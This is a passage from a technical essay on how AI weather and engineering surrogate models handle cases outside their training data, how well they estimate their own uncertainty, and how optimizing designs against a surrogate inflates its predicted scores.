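Learning from other regions may also explain an unexpectedly successful forecast. In April 2024, a storm dropped an average of 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours over a 100-kilometre-wide square in the Dubai area. The highest figure for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead. Another AI model, FuXi, predicted about 25 millimetres five days ahead and 44 millimetres one day ahead. The wind and humidity were each within their local ranges, but their combination, which carried an exceptional amount of moisture north, was new to the area.

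Sun and colleagues distinguish extrapolation, in which a model learns from weaker storms in the same place, from translocation, in which it learns from equally strong storms elsewhere. They found that the training data included many storms of the same type as the Dubai storm, with at least as much rain, in other parts of the northern hemisphere, and that GraphCast's prediction for Dubai depends on inputs from much of the globe. Retraining GraphCast without those storms would have taken too much computation, so they inferred translocation without testing it directly.

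Extrapolation is a less likely explanation, because GraphCast underpredicts even the heaviest rain inside its training range. Sun and colleagues looked at five of the wettest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, each with at least 90 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 millimetres, although its training data included a storm with 126 millimetres. Networks tend to smooth out small-scale detail, which probably explains part of the shortfall.

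How much accuracy a model loses depends on more than how rare the case is. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares the AI model Pangu-Weather with ECMWF's physics-based model on 104 typhoons. The error columns give the largest average error in the storm's position for forecasts up to five days ahead.

| Path of typhoon | Storms | Pangu-Weather | ECMWF | Pangu-Weather's error relative to ECMWF's, averaged over the forecast |
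|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 245 km | 277 km | 13.5% smaller |
| Looping | 7 | 241 km | 403 km | 32.9% smaller |
| Sudden turn | 14 | 400 km | 354 km | 9.4% larger |

Pangu-Weather had its largest advantage on looping typhoons, the rarest kind, though the sample included only seven. Xu and colleagues attribute the model's trouble with sudden turns to poor predictions of the fine structure at a storm's core, which affects how the storm interacts with the surrounding winds. These studies suggest that accuracy drops relatively little when a familiar pattern appears in a new place, and drops more when the outcome depends on features stronger or finer than those the model can reproduce.

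### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang and colleagues tested AI weather models on record heat, cold and wind over land in 2018 and 2020. A record was a value more extreme than any at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Counting each grid cell and time separately, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Most of the AI models predicted temperature better than ECMWF's high-resolution forecast over all days of the year, but ECMWF's forecast was better on the records at nearly every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data.

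The imaginary wing surrogate made the opposite error by continuing a trend that should have stopped. Engineers therefore can't assume that a surrogate will always overestimate or always underestimate outside its training data. A ceiling on predictions is most dangerous when a high value means failure, as with the peak stress in a part. When a high value means success, as with lift, a ceiling could lead engineers to reject a good design.

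In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that Zhang and colleagues' comparison was unfair. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, it predicts 35, which falls short of a record of 38. ECMWF's high-resolution forecast is a single simulation, so it can predict 40.

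Newer AI weather models produce many possible outcomes instead of one average. Wessel and colleagues compared two of them with ECMWF's ensemble of 50 simulations on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of record temperatures were higher than the temperature in every ECMWF simulation, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. For Google's WeatherNext 2, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent.

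A simple statistical correction reduced the figure for ECMWF's ensemble to between 9 and 16 per cent, so much of this gap came from errors that are easy to correct. The AI models still did better than the corrected ensemble on broader scores for extreme heat.

The size of the AI models' advantage also depends on which data are treated as the truth. The main results use ECMWF's operational analysis, which contains 795,818 heat records for 2022. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. The AI models' advantage was inconsistent when measured against ERA5. They were ahead again when compared with measurements from 5,778 weather stations, but 50 to 52 per cent of records were still higher than all their predictions, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for ECMWF's ensemble.

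Wessel and colleagues conclude that any weakness AI models have in extrapolating does not currently make them worse than the physics-based ensemble at forecasting record heat. They don't rule out that such a weakness exists. A local record may not require much extrapolation. London's record heat of July 2022 would be unremarkable in Seville, so a model trained on data from the whole world had examples of similar temperatures.

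The argument about averages is also less reassuring for engineers. Many solvers give a single answer for a given wing, so there is no spread of possible outcomes to average over, and a surrogate that falls short of that answer is wrong.

Newer models have also improved at forecasting cyclones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) evaluated forecasts of 178 cyclones from 2021 to 2023 and 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted storm locations better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately. But its peak winds were too weak, while the ensemble's were biased by less than 10 per cent on average. The spread of FGN's forecasts was also imperfectly calibrated.

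FGN reproduced the tendency of stronger winds to occur with lower pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83, close to the −0.88 in the reference data. These results don't contradict the FourCastNet experiment, because FGN's training data still included strong cyclones.

The peer-reviewed studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed show a similar pattern. AI models mostly do better on temperature extremes and cyclone tracks, while physics-based models tend to do better on the intensity of events. The reviewers found less evidence on record-breaking events, but it favours physics-based models.

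### Accuracy without the solver's physics

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that accurate AI weather models have learned the equations of the atmosphere. One reason is that the standard AI models lack the butterfly effect found in physics-based models, where tiny disturbances grow very quickly at small scales and then spread to larger ones.

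The researchers also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. One network had useful skill up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Predicting past weather with the real equations should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing make small errors grow very quickly when a simulation runs backwards.

They trace both results to the training data, which leave out the smallest and fastest motions. A network can learn how these motions usually affect the large-scale weather without reproducing the rapid error growth they cause, which makes its forecasts more accurate. Versions of Pangu-Weather with shorter time steps leave out less of the fast motion. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran them, error growth looked more like real physics, but the useful range of the forecasts fell from 9.3 days with 24-hour steps to 2.0 days with one-hour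 steps.

Surrogates trained on time-averaged flow may work in a similar way. They could learn the usual effect of turbulent eddies around familiar car bodies and predict their drag very well. They could then mispredict drag for a new body that produces different eddies, and high accuracy on the familiar bodies would be no evidence that they would get the new body right.

### What carries over to engineering

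The Earth's surface barely changes between forecasts, so the weather studies test unusual flow around a familiar shape. This is more like testing a known wing at a steeper angle than evaluating a new layout. Success at forecasting heat waves is therefore weak evidence that a surrogate trained on ordinary wings could accurately evaluate a wing that splits in two.

Engineers can often simulate cases missing from the training data, an advantage over forecasters, who can't add Category 5 cyclones to the historical record. The FourCastNet experiment suggests that training on these simulations would help, since the same architecture did fairly well on Category 5 storms when its training data included strong cyclones.

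Generating the data can still be slow. Ashton and colleagues point out that raw design files often contain gaps and overlapping surfaces that a CFD solver can't process, and that fixing them by hand can take weeks. Automatic repair is faster but alters the shape slightly. Engineers also need to know which cases are missing from the data.

A surrogate can help find cases that are rare or absent in its training data, even when its predictions for them are unreliable. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained a network on 100 simulated years from a relatively simple climate model. Used alone, the network gave the wrong frequency even for heat waves that occur every few decades. The researchers therefore ran 400 simulations with the climate model and paused them at intervals so that the network could predict which were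 heading towards a heat wave. They duplicated the promising ones, stopped some of the others, and corrected the final probabilities to account for this selection.

Lancelin and colleagues used a neural network's predictions to guide climate model simulations, which gave accurate frequencies for heat waves as rare as one in 50,000 years. The same number of ordinary simulations was accurate only up to about one in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method produced examples with up to about 100 times less computation than direct simulation. The climate model generated all the heat waves, so a bad prediction by the network mainly wasted computation. Lancelin and colleagues suggest training better networks on such events. An engineering team could similarly let a surrogate pick designs that might be close to failure, run the solver on them, and add the results to the training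 data.

### Remedies and how far they reach

Training on a wider range of designs is the most direct way to improve accuracy on new combinations of familiar parameters. It can also help with new shapes if the network can take them as input and the solver can fit a mesh around them. But the extra solver runs raise the break-even number, and no practical dataset covers every combination of 38 parameters.

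Developers can also build symmetries into a network. If engineers rotate a car and the wind together, the force on the car rotates with them. For any rotation R, a network F that respects this satisfies

F(Rx) = R F(x)

so one solver run covers every orientation of the same problem. This removes errors on cases that are new only because someone chose different coordinate axes. It doesn't help with the stalled wing, because tilting a wing while the wind direction stays fixed changes the physical problem.

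Nondimensional inputs do something similar for size and speed. The Reynolds number, which compares a fluid's inertia with its viscosity, is speed times length divided by the fluid's kinematic viscosity. A wing one metre from front to back at 60 metres per second has a Reynolds number of about 4 million in ordinary air. A wing of the same shape but twice the size has the same Reynolds number at half the speed. Air compresses little at either speed, so the two wings have nearly the same lift coefficient. A surrogate that takes raw length and speed as inputs might have to extrapolate to the larger wing, while one that takes the Reynolds number would not. Nondimensional inputs don't help with the stall either, because the angle is already a pure number.

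When engineers can run the solver only a few times, it is often best to run it on the candidate design and its neighbours. Runs at angles of attack of 14, 16 and 18 degrees would show roughly where lift stops rising, and engineers could train the surrogate further on the results. This can work for new combinations and, if meshing succeeds, for new shapes.

However, a small amount of new data may not fully correct what a network learned earlier. FGN and a version of GenCast, another AI model, were trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's analyses, which contain stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that both models still produced storms about as weak as ERA5's, but caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 caused the weakness.

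Another option is to keep part of the physics model in the system. Messori and colleagues report that hybrids, such as networks that correct a physics-based forecast, give some of the largest and most consistent improvements on extreme weather. In engineering, a network could correct a fast, approximate solver. At 18 degrees, such a hybrid would start from an approximate calculation of the stalled flow, and the network would only have to predict the remaining error. That error could still be unlike those in the training data, particularly if the fast solver handles separated flow badly.

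These methods can handle physical effects missing from the training data, such as ground effect, if the solver's equations describe them. For effects the equations leave out, such as the way ice builds up on a particular wing, engineers need to add measurements from a physical test.

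## How surrogates estimate their own uncertainty

A surrogate may wrongly predict a lift coefficient of 1.8 for a stalled wing, and that number looks no different from an accurate prediction at a 10-degree angle of attack. Uncertainty quantification adds an estimate of how wrong each prediction may be. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the example of a predicted product life of 1,000 hours, which is of little value until engineers know how accurate the model is.

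The second output is often a standard deviation, σ. If errors follow a normal distribution, the range from 1.96σ below the prediction to 1.96σ above it should contain the solver's answer 95 per cent of the time. This range does not account for errors in the solver itself.

### Uncertainty that more data would reduce

Statisticians distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome itself. More training examples near a design reduce the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. The two variances add up:

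total variance = epistemic variance + aleatoric variance

Most solver data contain no randomness, because a steady simulation of the same wing gives the same answer every time. A network with an output for aleatoric variance will still predict some. According to NVIDIA's *Uncertainty Quantification*, a guide to the company's surrogate software, this variance represents what the network can't reproduce even after training, such as a shock wave that it always blurs. The guide calls this model discrepancy, but engineers normally use that term for the difference between a solver's results and reality, so "misfit variance" is less confusing.

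An uncertainty interval has to cover both the epistemic part and the misfit, but engineers should respond to them differently. If the epistemic part is large, as it is for the stalled wing, they can run the solver on more designs like the one in question. If the misfit is large, they probably need a better network.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process bases its uncertainty on the distance between a new design and the training examples. A formula, the kernel, converts distance into similarity. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, an NVIDIA study of surrogates for computer-aided engineering, used

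k(r) = σ_f² (1 + √5 r + 5r²/3) e^(−√5 r)

Here r is the distance, in units of a length scale that training sets, and σ_f² is the variance far from any data. With a single noise-free training example, the variance at distance r is

σ²(r) = σ_f² (1 − ρ²), where ρ = k(r)/σ_f²

So σ is zero at the example, 56 per cent of σ_f at half a length scale, 85 per cent at one and 99 per cent at two. With many examples, the formula becomes

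σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) K⁻¹ k(X, x)

where X is the set of training designs and K is the table of kernel values for every pair of them. The subtracted term is the amount by which the data reduce the uncertainty.

The predicted standard deviation, σ, stops growing beyond about two length scales from the training data, so a design slightly past that distance gets the same σ as one far past it. This maximum comes from the training data, and errors can exceed it when a design involves physics the data don't cover.

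Inverting K becomes impractical for large datasets. Tangsali and colleagues therefore used a neural network to turn each point on a surface into 17 numbers, and compared these with 1,024 learned reference points instead of every example. A single pass through the network gives the prediction, the epistemic variance and the misfit variance. The conversion into 17 numbers is the weak point, because if the network gives an unfamiliar shape nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, the Gaussian process computes a small distance and a small σ. NVIDIA rates this method as the hardest in its guide to get right, because a poor training recipe can make the variance collapse.

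### Dropout and ensembles

Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's internal units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the switching on during prediction. Engineers run the network n times on the same design, get predictions s₁ to sₙ with mean s̄, and compute

σ² = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)

Monte Carlo dropout takes one training run and typically 20 to 30 passes per design. The error bars depend partly on the share of units switched off, so an engineer who sets that share by hand influences them. Tangsali and colleagues used concrete dropout, a version that learns each layer's share during training. Standard software turns dropout off for prediction, and a developer who forgets to turn it back on gets a σ of exactly zero everywhere, with no error message.

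A deep ensemble applies the same formula to several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Five networks need five training runs, but they can share the solver data. In the earlier example, using five networks would raise the number of predictions needed to break even from 1,050 to 1,250. An ensemble therefore adds relatively little to the total computing time when solver runs take up most of it.

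An estimate of σ from a few predictions is rough. With n predictions, its relative error under ideal conditions is about 1/√(2(n − 1)), which is 35 per cent for five networks and 16 per cent for 20 dropout passes.

A more serious weakness is that dropout and ensembles measure disagreement between predictions, using a formula that does not include the training designs. Suppose the error of network i is b + dᵢ, where b is an error shared by all the networks and dᵢ is specific to that network. Subtracting the mean removes b, so σ depends only on the dᵢ. Networks with the same training data, architecture and loss can easily have a large b. For example, five networks trained on wings at angles of attack up to 12 degrees might all extend the linear trend in lift and predict lift coefficients of 1.78, 1.79, 1.80, 1.81 and 1.82 at 18 degrees. Then σ is 0.016 and the 95 per cent interval runs from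 1.77 to 1.83. If the true value is 1.1, the error is 44 times σ.

Ensembles can still work well when the training data are consistent with more than one answer. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) trained Fourier neural operators to predict how heat spreads in one dimension. They trained on diffusivities (which set how fast heat spreads) from 1 to 5 and tested on diffusivities from 7 to 8. The true solution lay within three standard deviations of the ensemble's prediction, but outside the ranges from the other methods, including dropout.

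Mouli and colleagues examined the internal values of the ten networks to find out why. The networks had very different weights. On familiar inputs, their last layers turned different internal values into nearly the same answer, because training had forced them to match the data there. On unfamiliar inputs, the differences carried through to the output. This explains how an ensemble can respond to unfamiliar inputs without measuring their distance from the training data, but it doesn't guarantee that the size of the networks' disagreement will match the size of their error.

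### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses the surrogate's past errors to set the width of an interval, and it works with any surrogate. In its simplest form, engineers hold back m designs from training, run both the solver and the surrogate on them, and sort the absolute errors from smallest to largest. For an interval that should contain the solver's answer with probability 1 − α, they find

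k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up, and take the k-th smallest error, Q. The interval for a new design is its prediction plus or minus Q. With 100 calibration designs and a target of 90 per cent, k is 91.

If the new design comes from the same source as the calibration designs, its error is equally likely to take any rank among the 101 errors. The chance that it ranks 91st or lower is therefore 91/101, just over 90 per cent. The errors need not be normally distributed, and the surrogate need not be accurate, since a bad surrogate just gets wide intervals. A 90 per cent interval requires at least 9 calibration designs, and a 99 per cent interval at least 99.

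The arithmetic takes almost no computation, but the held-back simulations may take a lot. In the car dataset DrivAerML, 100 cars took 6.1 million processor-hours to simulate, and setting them aside means they can't be used for training.

Jia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates*, reduced this waste. They divided 400 cars from that dataset into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts. They then collected each network's errors on the part it had not trained on, so every car could contribute to both training and calibration. The networks predicted a range for each car's drag coefficient, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and calibration widened the range according to how often and how far the solver's value had fallen outside it.

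On 50 test cars, the raw 90 per cent ranges contained the solver's drag 84 per cent of the time. Calibration raised this coverage to 94 per cent, or 47 cars. With a simpler split of the data, calibration raised it from 82 to 88 per cent. Pooling the errors also made coverage depend less on which cars were in the calibration set. When Jia and colleagues repeatedly redrew that set, the standard deviation of coverage fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.1.

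The guarantee is an average over designs, so coverage for a particular design may be lower. If one wing in ten is unusual, intervals that contain the truth for 98 per cent of ordinary wings and only 18 per cent of unusual ones still have 90 per cent coverage overall. Errors at neighbouring points on a car also tend to be correlated, so coverage could be very poor on a few cars even if it is 90 per cent over all surface points.

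The guarantee doesn't hold if the new design comes from a different source than the calibration designs, because its error is then no longer equally likely to take any rank. Suppose the calibration wings are all below 12 degrees and Q is 0.02. The interval for the stalled wing is 1.78 to 1.82, which would miss the solver's answer no matter how many calibration wings the engineers had used. The guarantee also fails for an AI designer that searches for high scores, even if every parameter stays within range, because it doesn't draw its wings the way the calibration set was drawn. Variants that score designs by equation residuals need no solver results for calibration, but they still rely on new designs coming from the same source as the calibration designs.

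### NVIDIA's test on three body styles

Tangsali and colleagues compared a Gaussian process, concrete dropout and an ensemble of five networks on the same type of transformer. The networks predicted pressure and friction over each car's surface. They were trained on 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail. The test set had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and 100 estates, whose roofs continue to a steep tail.

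Before any correction, most intervals were far too narrow, even on fastbacks. The Gaussian process did best, but mainly because it was the only method with a misfit variance. Its epistemic σ, the part that responds to distance, was less than a tenth of its total σ and so contributed only about 1 per cent of the variance. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that intervals need a misfit term than that accounting for distance improves them.

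Tangsali and colleagues then rescaled the uncertainties. They used 100 other fastbacks to compute, for pressure and each component of friction, the factor

c = √(average of e²/σ²)

where e is the error at a point, and multiplied every σ by it. The factors were 1.2 to 1.4 for the Gaussian process, 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble and 3.6 to 5.0 for dropout. The table gives the percentage of surface values for which the nominal 95 per cent interval contained the solver's value.

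| Method | Fastbacks, raw | Fastbacks, rescaled | Notchbacks, rescaled | Estates, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 90.0 | 94.9 | 92.7 | 91.1 |
| Dropout | 51.1 | 94.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
| Ensemble | 68.1 | 95.4 | 94.7 | 94.7 |

Rescaling corrected the intervals on fastbacks and left them only slightly too narrow on the other cars. These results are reassuring, but they are averages over pressure and three components of friction. On estates, the ensemble's pressure errors grew much more than its friction errors.

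The researchers also tested whether the uncertainty could reveal that a car was not a fastback. They scored each car by its average σ and measured how well the scores separated the body styles, using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen non-fastback has a higher score than a randomly chosen fastback. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

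For notchbacks the AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.56, so none of the methods distinguished them from fastbacks. This did little harm, because pressure errors were only 4 to 5 per cent larger on notchbacks, even though the change of body style is obvious to a person.

Estates were harder to predict but easier to detect. The AUROC for distinguishing estates from fastbacks was 0.65 for dropout, 0.72 for the Gaussian process and 0.88 for the ensemble. Even at 0.88, a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of fastbacks would catch only about half the estates, assuming the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with the same spread.

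Uncertainty also grew more slowly than error. Tangsali and colleagues define a growth ratio,

growth ratio = (σ_new / σ_old) / (error_new / error_old)

which is 1 when the two rise in proportion. From fastbacks to estates, the ensemble's pressure error rose by 35 per cent and its σ by 11 per cent, a ratio of 0.82. The ratios for the Gaussian process and dropout were 0.84 and 0.87. Rescaling can't change this ratio, because it multiplies σ by the same factor for both kinds of car.

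### Steeper angles and harder crashes

The NVIDIA study's second test resembles the imaginary stalled-wing example. Tangsali and colleagues trained their models on 645 simulations of two-dimensional wing sections at angles from −2.5 to 12.5 degrees, and tested them on 196 simulations at angles up to about 2.5 degrees beyond either end of that range. They calibrated the Gaussian process and dropout on 159 simulations at angles within the training range, and did not test an ensemble.

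At the unfamiliar angles, errors were, in root-mean-square terms, 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and 2.0 times for dropout. If the errors followed a normal distribution, a nominal 95 per cent interval would contain the solver's answer about a third of the time for the Gaussian process and two thirds for dropout. Dropout's advantage is partly misleading, because its predictions were already about twice as inaccurate as the Gaussian process's at familiar angles, so its errors had less room to grow. The growth ratios were 0.70 and 0.77.

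Yet the Gaussian process was good at detecting the unfamiliar angles, with an AUROC of 0.91 for its epistemic uncertainty, compared with 0.77 for dropout. A method can therefore flag a case as unfamiliar and still greatly understate the error.

The best detector also varies from problem to problem. *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on a surrogate for molecular simulations of flow behind a cylinder. The mildest test used data from a more distant part of the same flow. In that test, an ensemble of the surrogate's first network, which compresses the flow, had an AUROC of 0.95. With a second network added to predict how the flow changes over time, the ensemble's AUROC dropped to 0.54, while the Gaussian process stayed near 1.0 throughout.

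The likely cause is that Ebert and colleagues trained all the second networks on the output of the same first network, so most of the pairs in the ensemble were mismatched. Another method, a Laplace approximation, had an AUROC near zero on a simple flow between two plates, so it almost always gave the unfamiliar flow a lower uncertainty than the familiar one. Each test had only five runs, but a result this lopsided is a good reason to test a detector before relying on it.

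The crash test in the NVIDIA study shows that σ can also fail on designs within the training range. Tangsali and colleagues used the 150 simulations from the earlier NVIDIA and General Motors work and held back seven for the final test. Across the simulations, 33 parts of a car body vary in thickness by up to 20 per cent. After calibration, the Gaussian process's 95 per cent intervals contained the solver's value 93 per cent of the time at 185 points near the driver and passenger.

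In two of the seven crashes, the structure's rebound dominated the motion. The Gaussian process's errors in those two were 3.5 times as large as in the other five, but its estimated uncertainty was the same. Dropout's errors were 1.8 times as large on its harder crashes, but its estimated uncertainty was slightly lower. Seven crashes is a small sample. Still, the overall coverage looked fine, so an engineer who relied on it would have had no warning about the two worst predictions.

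### From a field to a drag figure

Engineers usually set requirements for quantities such as drag, while most of these methods give a σ for each point on the surface. Drag is a weighted sum over the surface, and the variance of a sum depends on how the errors move together:

variance of drag = Σ aᵢ² σᵢ² + Σ aᵢ aⱼ cov(i, j), with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j

Here aᵢ is the weight of point i, and the covariance cov(i, j) is positive when errors at points i and j tend to have the same sign. Suppose that drag were a plain average of 10,000 surface values, each with a σ of 10 per cent. The σ of the average would be 0.1 per cent if the errors were independent, because they would nearly cancel, but 10 per cent if they were perfectly correlated. Each point has the same σ in both cases, so the pointwise values alone can't determine the uncertainty of the drag.

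Tangsali and colleagues estimated drag uncertainty in two ways. They first treated the points as independent, then used separate drag figures computed from each dropout pass or ensemble member. The average σ differed between the two methods by a factor of about 1.1 for dropout and 15 to 22 for the ensemble. This suggests that ensemble members differ over large areas of the car, while dropout mostly varies the prediction from point to point. The Gaussian process gave no sampled fields, so they could use only the first method for it.

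Even the better calculation did not reliably identify the cars with the largest drag errors. Small changes in the errors over the surface can change how the cars rank, and no ranking can reveal an overestimate of drag that is similar on every car. For drag alone, calibrating the drag predictions directly, as Jia and colleagues did, is often simpler.

### Separate detectors of unfamiliar designs

Another approach leaves the surrogate as it is and adds a separate test that decides whether to use its answer. In 2022, Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022), in *SmOOD*, developed such a test with the aircraft maker Bombardier. Their surrogates predicted an aircraft's maximum take-off weight, time to climb and required runway length from 15 design variables. The solver's outputs mostly change smoothly as the design changes, so the researchers looked for places where the surrogate's output is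 unusually sensitive. One of their measures is

sensitivity at x = average of |f(x + Δ) − f(x)|

where f is the surrogate and Δ a small random change to the inputs. They trained a classifier to recognize the sensitivity patterns of designs with large errors. It caught about 85 per cent of such designs on average. Sending the flagged designs to the solver reduced the overall error by about 35 per cent, and the combined system was still 58 times faster than the solver alone.

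In this work, "out of distribution" means that the surrogate's error is large, whether or not the design looks strange, which is the more useful definition for judging designs. But Ben Braiek and colleagues sampled their training and test designs from the same space, so the 85 per cent figure is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a new kind of aircraft. The method would probably miss the stalled wing, because a surrogate that continues a straight line is no more sensitive at 18 degrees than at 10.

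LADDR, from North Carolina State University and Idaho National Laboratory, measures distance directly. Chen, Dinh and Bao (2023), in *Model Agnostic Reliability Quantification of Machine Learning Models*, define the reliability of a prediction as

L = e^(−2D)

where D is the distance to the nearest training example, with a separate scale for each variable. They accepted predictions with L above 0.5, which means D below about 0.35.

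The test used a digital twin that predicts the peak fuel temperature in an experimental nuclear reactor when a coolant pump slows down. In training, the pump kept at least 52 per cent of its normal speed, and in the hardest test it fell to 39 per cent or less. Chen and colleagues deliberately used a weak surrogate and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 10°C of the simulation. Of 14,535 predictions, 29 per cent were wrong. LADDR rejected nine tenths of the wrong predictions, so 5.5 per cent of those it accepted were wrong. It also rejected about a third of the correct predictions (3,487).

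LADDR compared only three variables. If engineers scattered 4,239 designs, the number of wings in SuperWing, at random through a 38-dimensional box, the design nearest to a new one would typically be more than half as far from it as the average design. Almost every wing would then look unfamiliar, and a distance scale large enough to accept ordinary wings might also accept strange ones.

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) describes a newer detector that uses the surrogate's internal numbers instead of the raw variables. The surrogate converts each shape into a list of numbers, which the detector compares with the lists for past designs. Three tests measure straight-line distance, distance to the nearest neighbours and the angle between the lists, and a shape counts as familiar if it passes two of them. The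 thresholds come from leaving out each past design in turn and measuring how far it lies from the rest. Like the Gaussian process, this detector fails if the network gives an unfamiliar shape internal numbers similar to those of past designs.

Detectors can also monitor the model that generates designs. *Generative Inverse Design with Abstention via Diagonal Flow Matching* (2026) studies a model that takes a performance target and generates a design to meet it. The paper tests whether the system can detect targets that fall outside the training range by 2 to 8 per cent of each quantity's range. One signal comes from feeding the generated design back through the model to check whether it reproduces the target. Another is the spread among five separately trained models. These checks could stop an AI designer from answering an impossible request with a plausible-looking wing. But like other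 measures of disagreement between models, the second signal fails when all the models share an error.

### Ranking designs and certifying them

These estimates are most useful for deciding which predictions to check. In the NVIDIA study, the rank correlation between σ and error across a car's surface was between 0.55 and 0.73, high enough to help engineers find the regions where a prediction is likely to be poor. Ranking whole cars was harder. When Tangsali and colleagues simulated sending the most uncertain cars to the solver, the pressure errors of the remaining cars fell only modestly. Ranking doesn't depend on the scale of σ, so error bars that are five times too narrow can still put designs in a useful order.

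The scale of σ matters a great deal for certification. Suppose a wing needs a lift-to-drag ratio of at least 18, and a surrogate predicts 19 with a σ of 0.5. If σ is right and errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 2 per cent chance that the solver would give a ratio below 18, which would make accepting the wing a mistake. If errors are 4.7 times as large as stated, as they were for the Gaussian process at unfamiliar angles, the chance is about 33 per cent.

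More calibration on familiar designs wouldn't reveal the difference. To measure it, engineers would need solver results for designs like the new one, and if they had those, they would depend much less on the surrogate's σ. A high σ is therefore a good reason to run the solver, but a low σ doesn't justify skipping it when the design is unfamiliar.

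## What happens when designs are optimized against a surrogate

An AI designer submits the wing with the best predicted score out of thousands. The surrogate is more likely to have overestimated that wing's performance than that of a wing picked at random, even if every candidate resembles the training data. The surrogate's error on a test set doesn't reflect this effect, because the test designs weren't chosen for their predicted scores.

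### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a surrogate scores 10,000 equally good wings, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The largest of 10,000 such errors is typically about 3.85 standard deviations above zero, so the top-scoring wing looks about 7.7 per cent better than it is. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. The overestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 5.0 per cent for 100 wings to 9.7 per cent for a million.

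Real candidates differ in quality. If true quality varies with standard deviation τ and the errors have standard deviation σ, then on average

true advantage of a wing = predicted advantage × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the wings' true performance and the surrogate's errors both have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, the top scorer of 10,000 looks 10.9 per cent better than the average wing, but only half of that is real. Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the score. If all the errors have the same spread, the correction doesn't change the ranking, and the top scorer is still the best choice. But if the requirement is 8 per cent above average, trusting the uncorrected score leads to a false accept, because the wing is predicted to be 10.9 per cent above average and is really 5.4 per cent above.

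Picking the top scorer works poorly when some predictions are less reliable than others. Suppose all 10,000 wings are equally good again, but 9,900 are familiar, with errors of 1 per cent, and 100 are unfamiliar, with errors of 5 per cent. The best-looking familiar wing will appear about 3.9 per cent better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar wing about 12.5 per cent better. The top scorer will therefore nearly always be one of the 100 unfamiliar wings.

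### Why search is worse than selection

Selection from a fixed list can only pick up errors that the list happens to contain. An optimizer makes new candidates, and it uses the scores so far to decide where to look next. Write the surrogate's prediction for a design x as

s(x) = h(x) + e(x)

where h is the solver's result and e is the surrogate's overestimate. Software can compute how a neural network's output changes with each of its inputs, and a gradient-based optimizer changes the design in whatever direction raises the score fastest:

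∇s = ∇h + ∇e

The optimizer receives only the sum, so it follows a growing overestimate as readily as a real improvement.

An optimizer can move a surrogate's error much further when the design has many variables. Suppose 256 numbers describe a design, and a small change to any one of them moves the error up or down by 0.1 per cent. If someone changes all 256 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the error typically moves by √256 × 0.1 = 1.6 per cent. An optimizer that follows the error's gradient chooses every change so that the effects add up, to 25.6 per cent. With 38 variables, the figures are 0.6 and 3.8 per cent.

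Much the same arithmetic helps explain adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker finds them by following the classifier's gradient. A design optimizer does a very similar calculation, though nobody is trying to fool the surrogate, and it can produce an adversarial design, one whose predicted performance is far better than its real performance.

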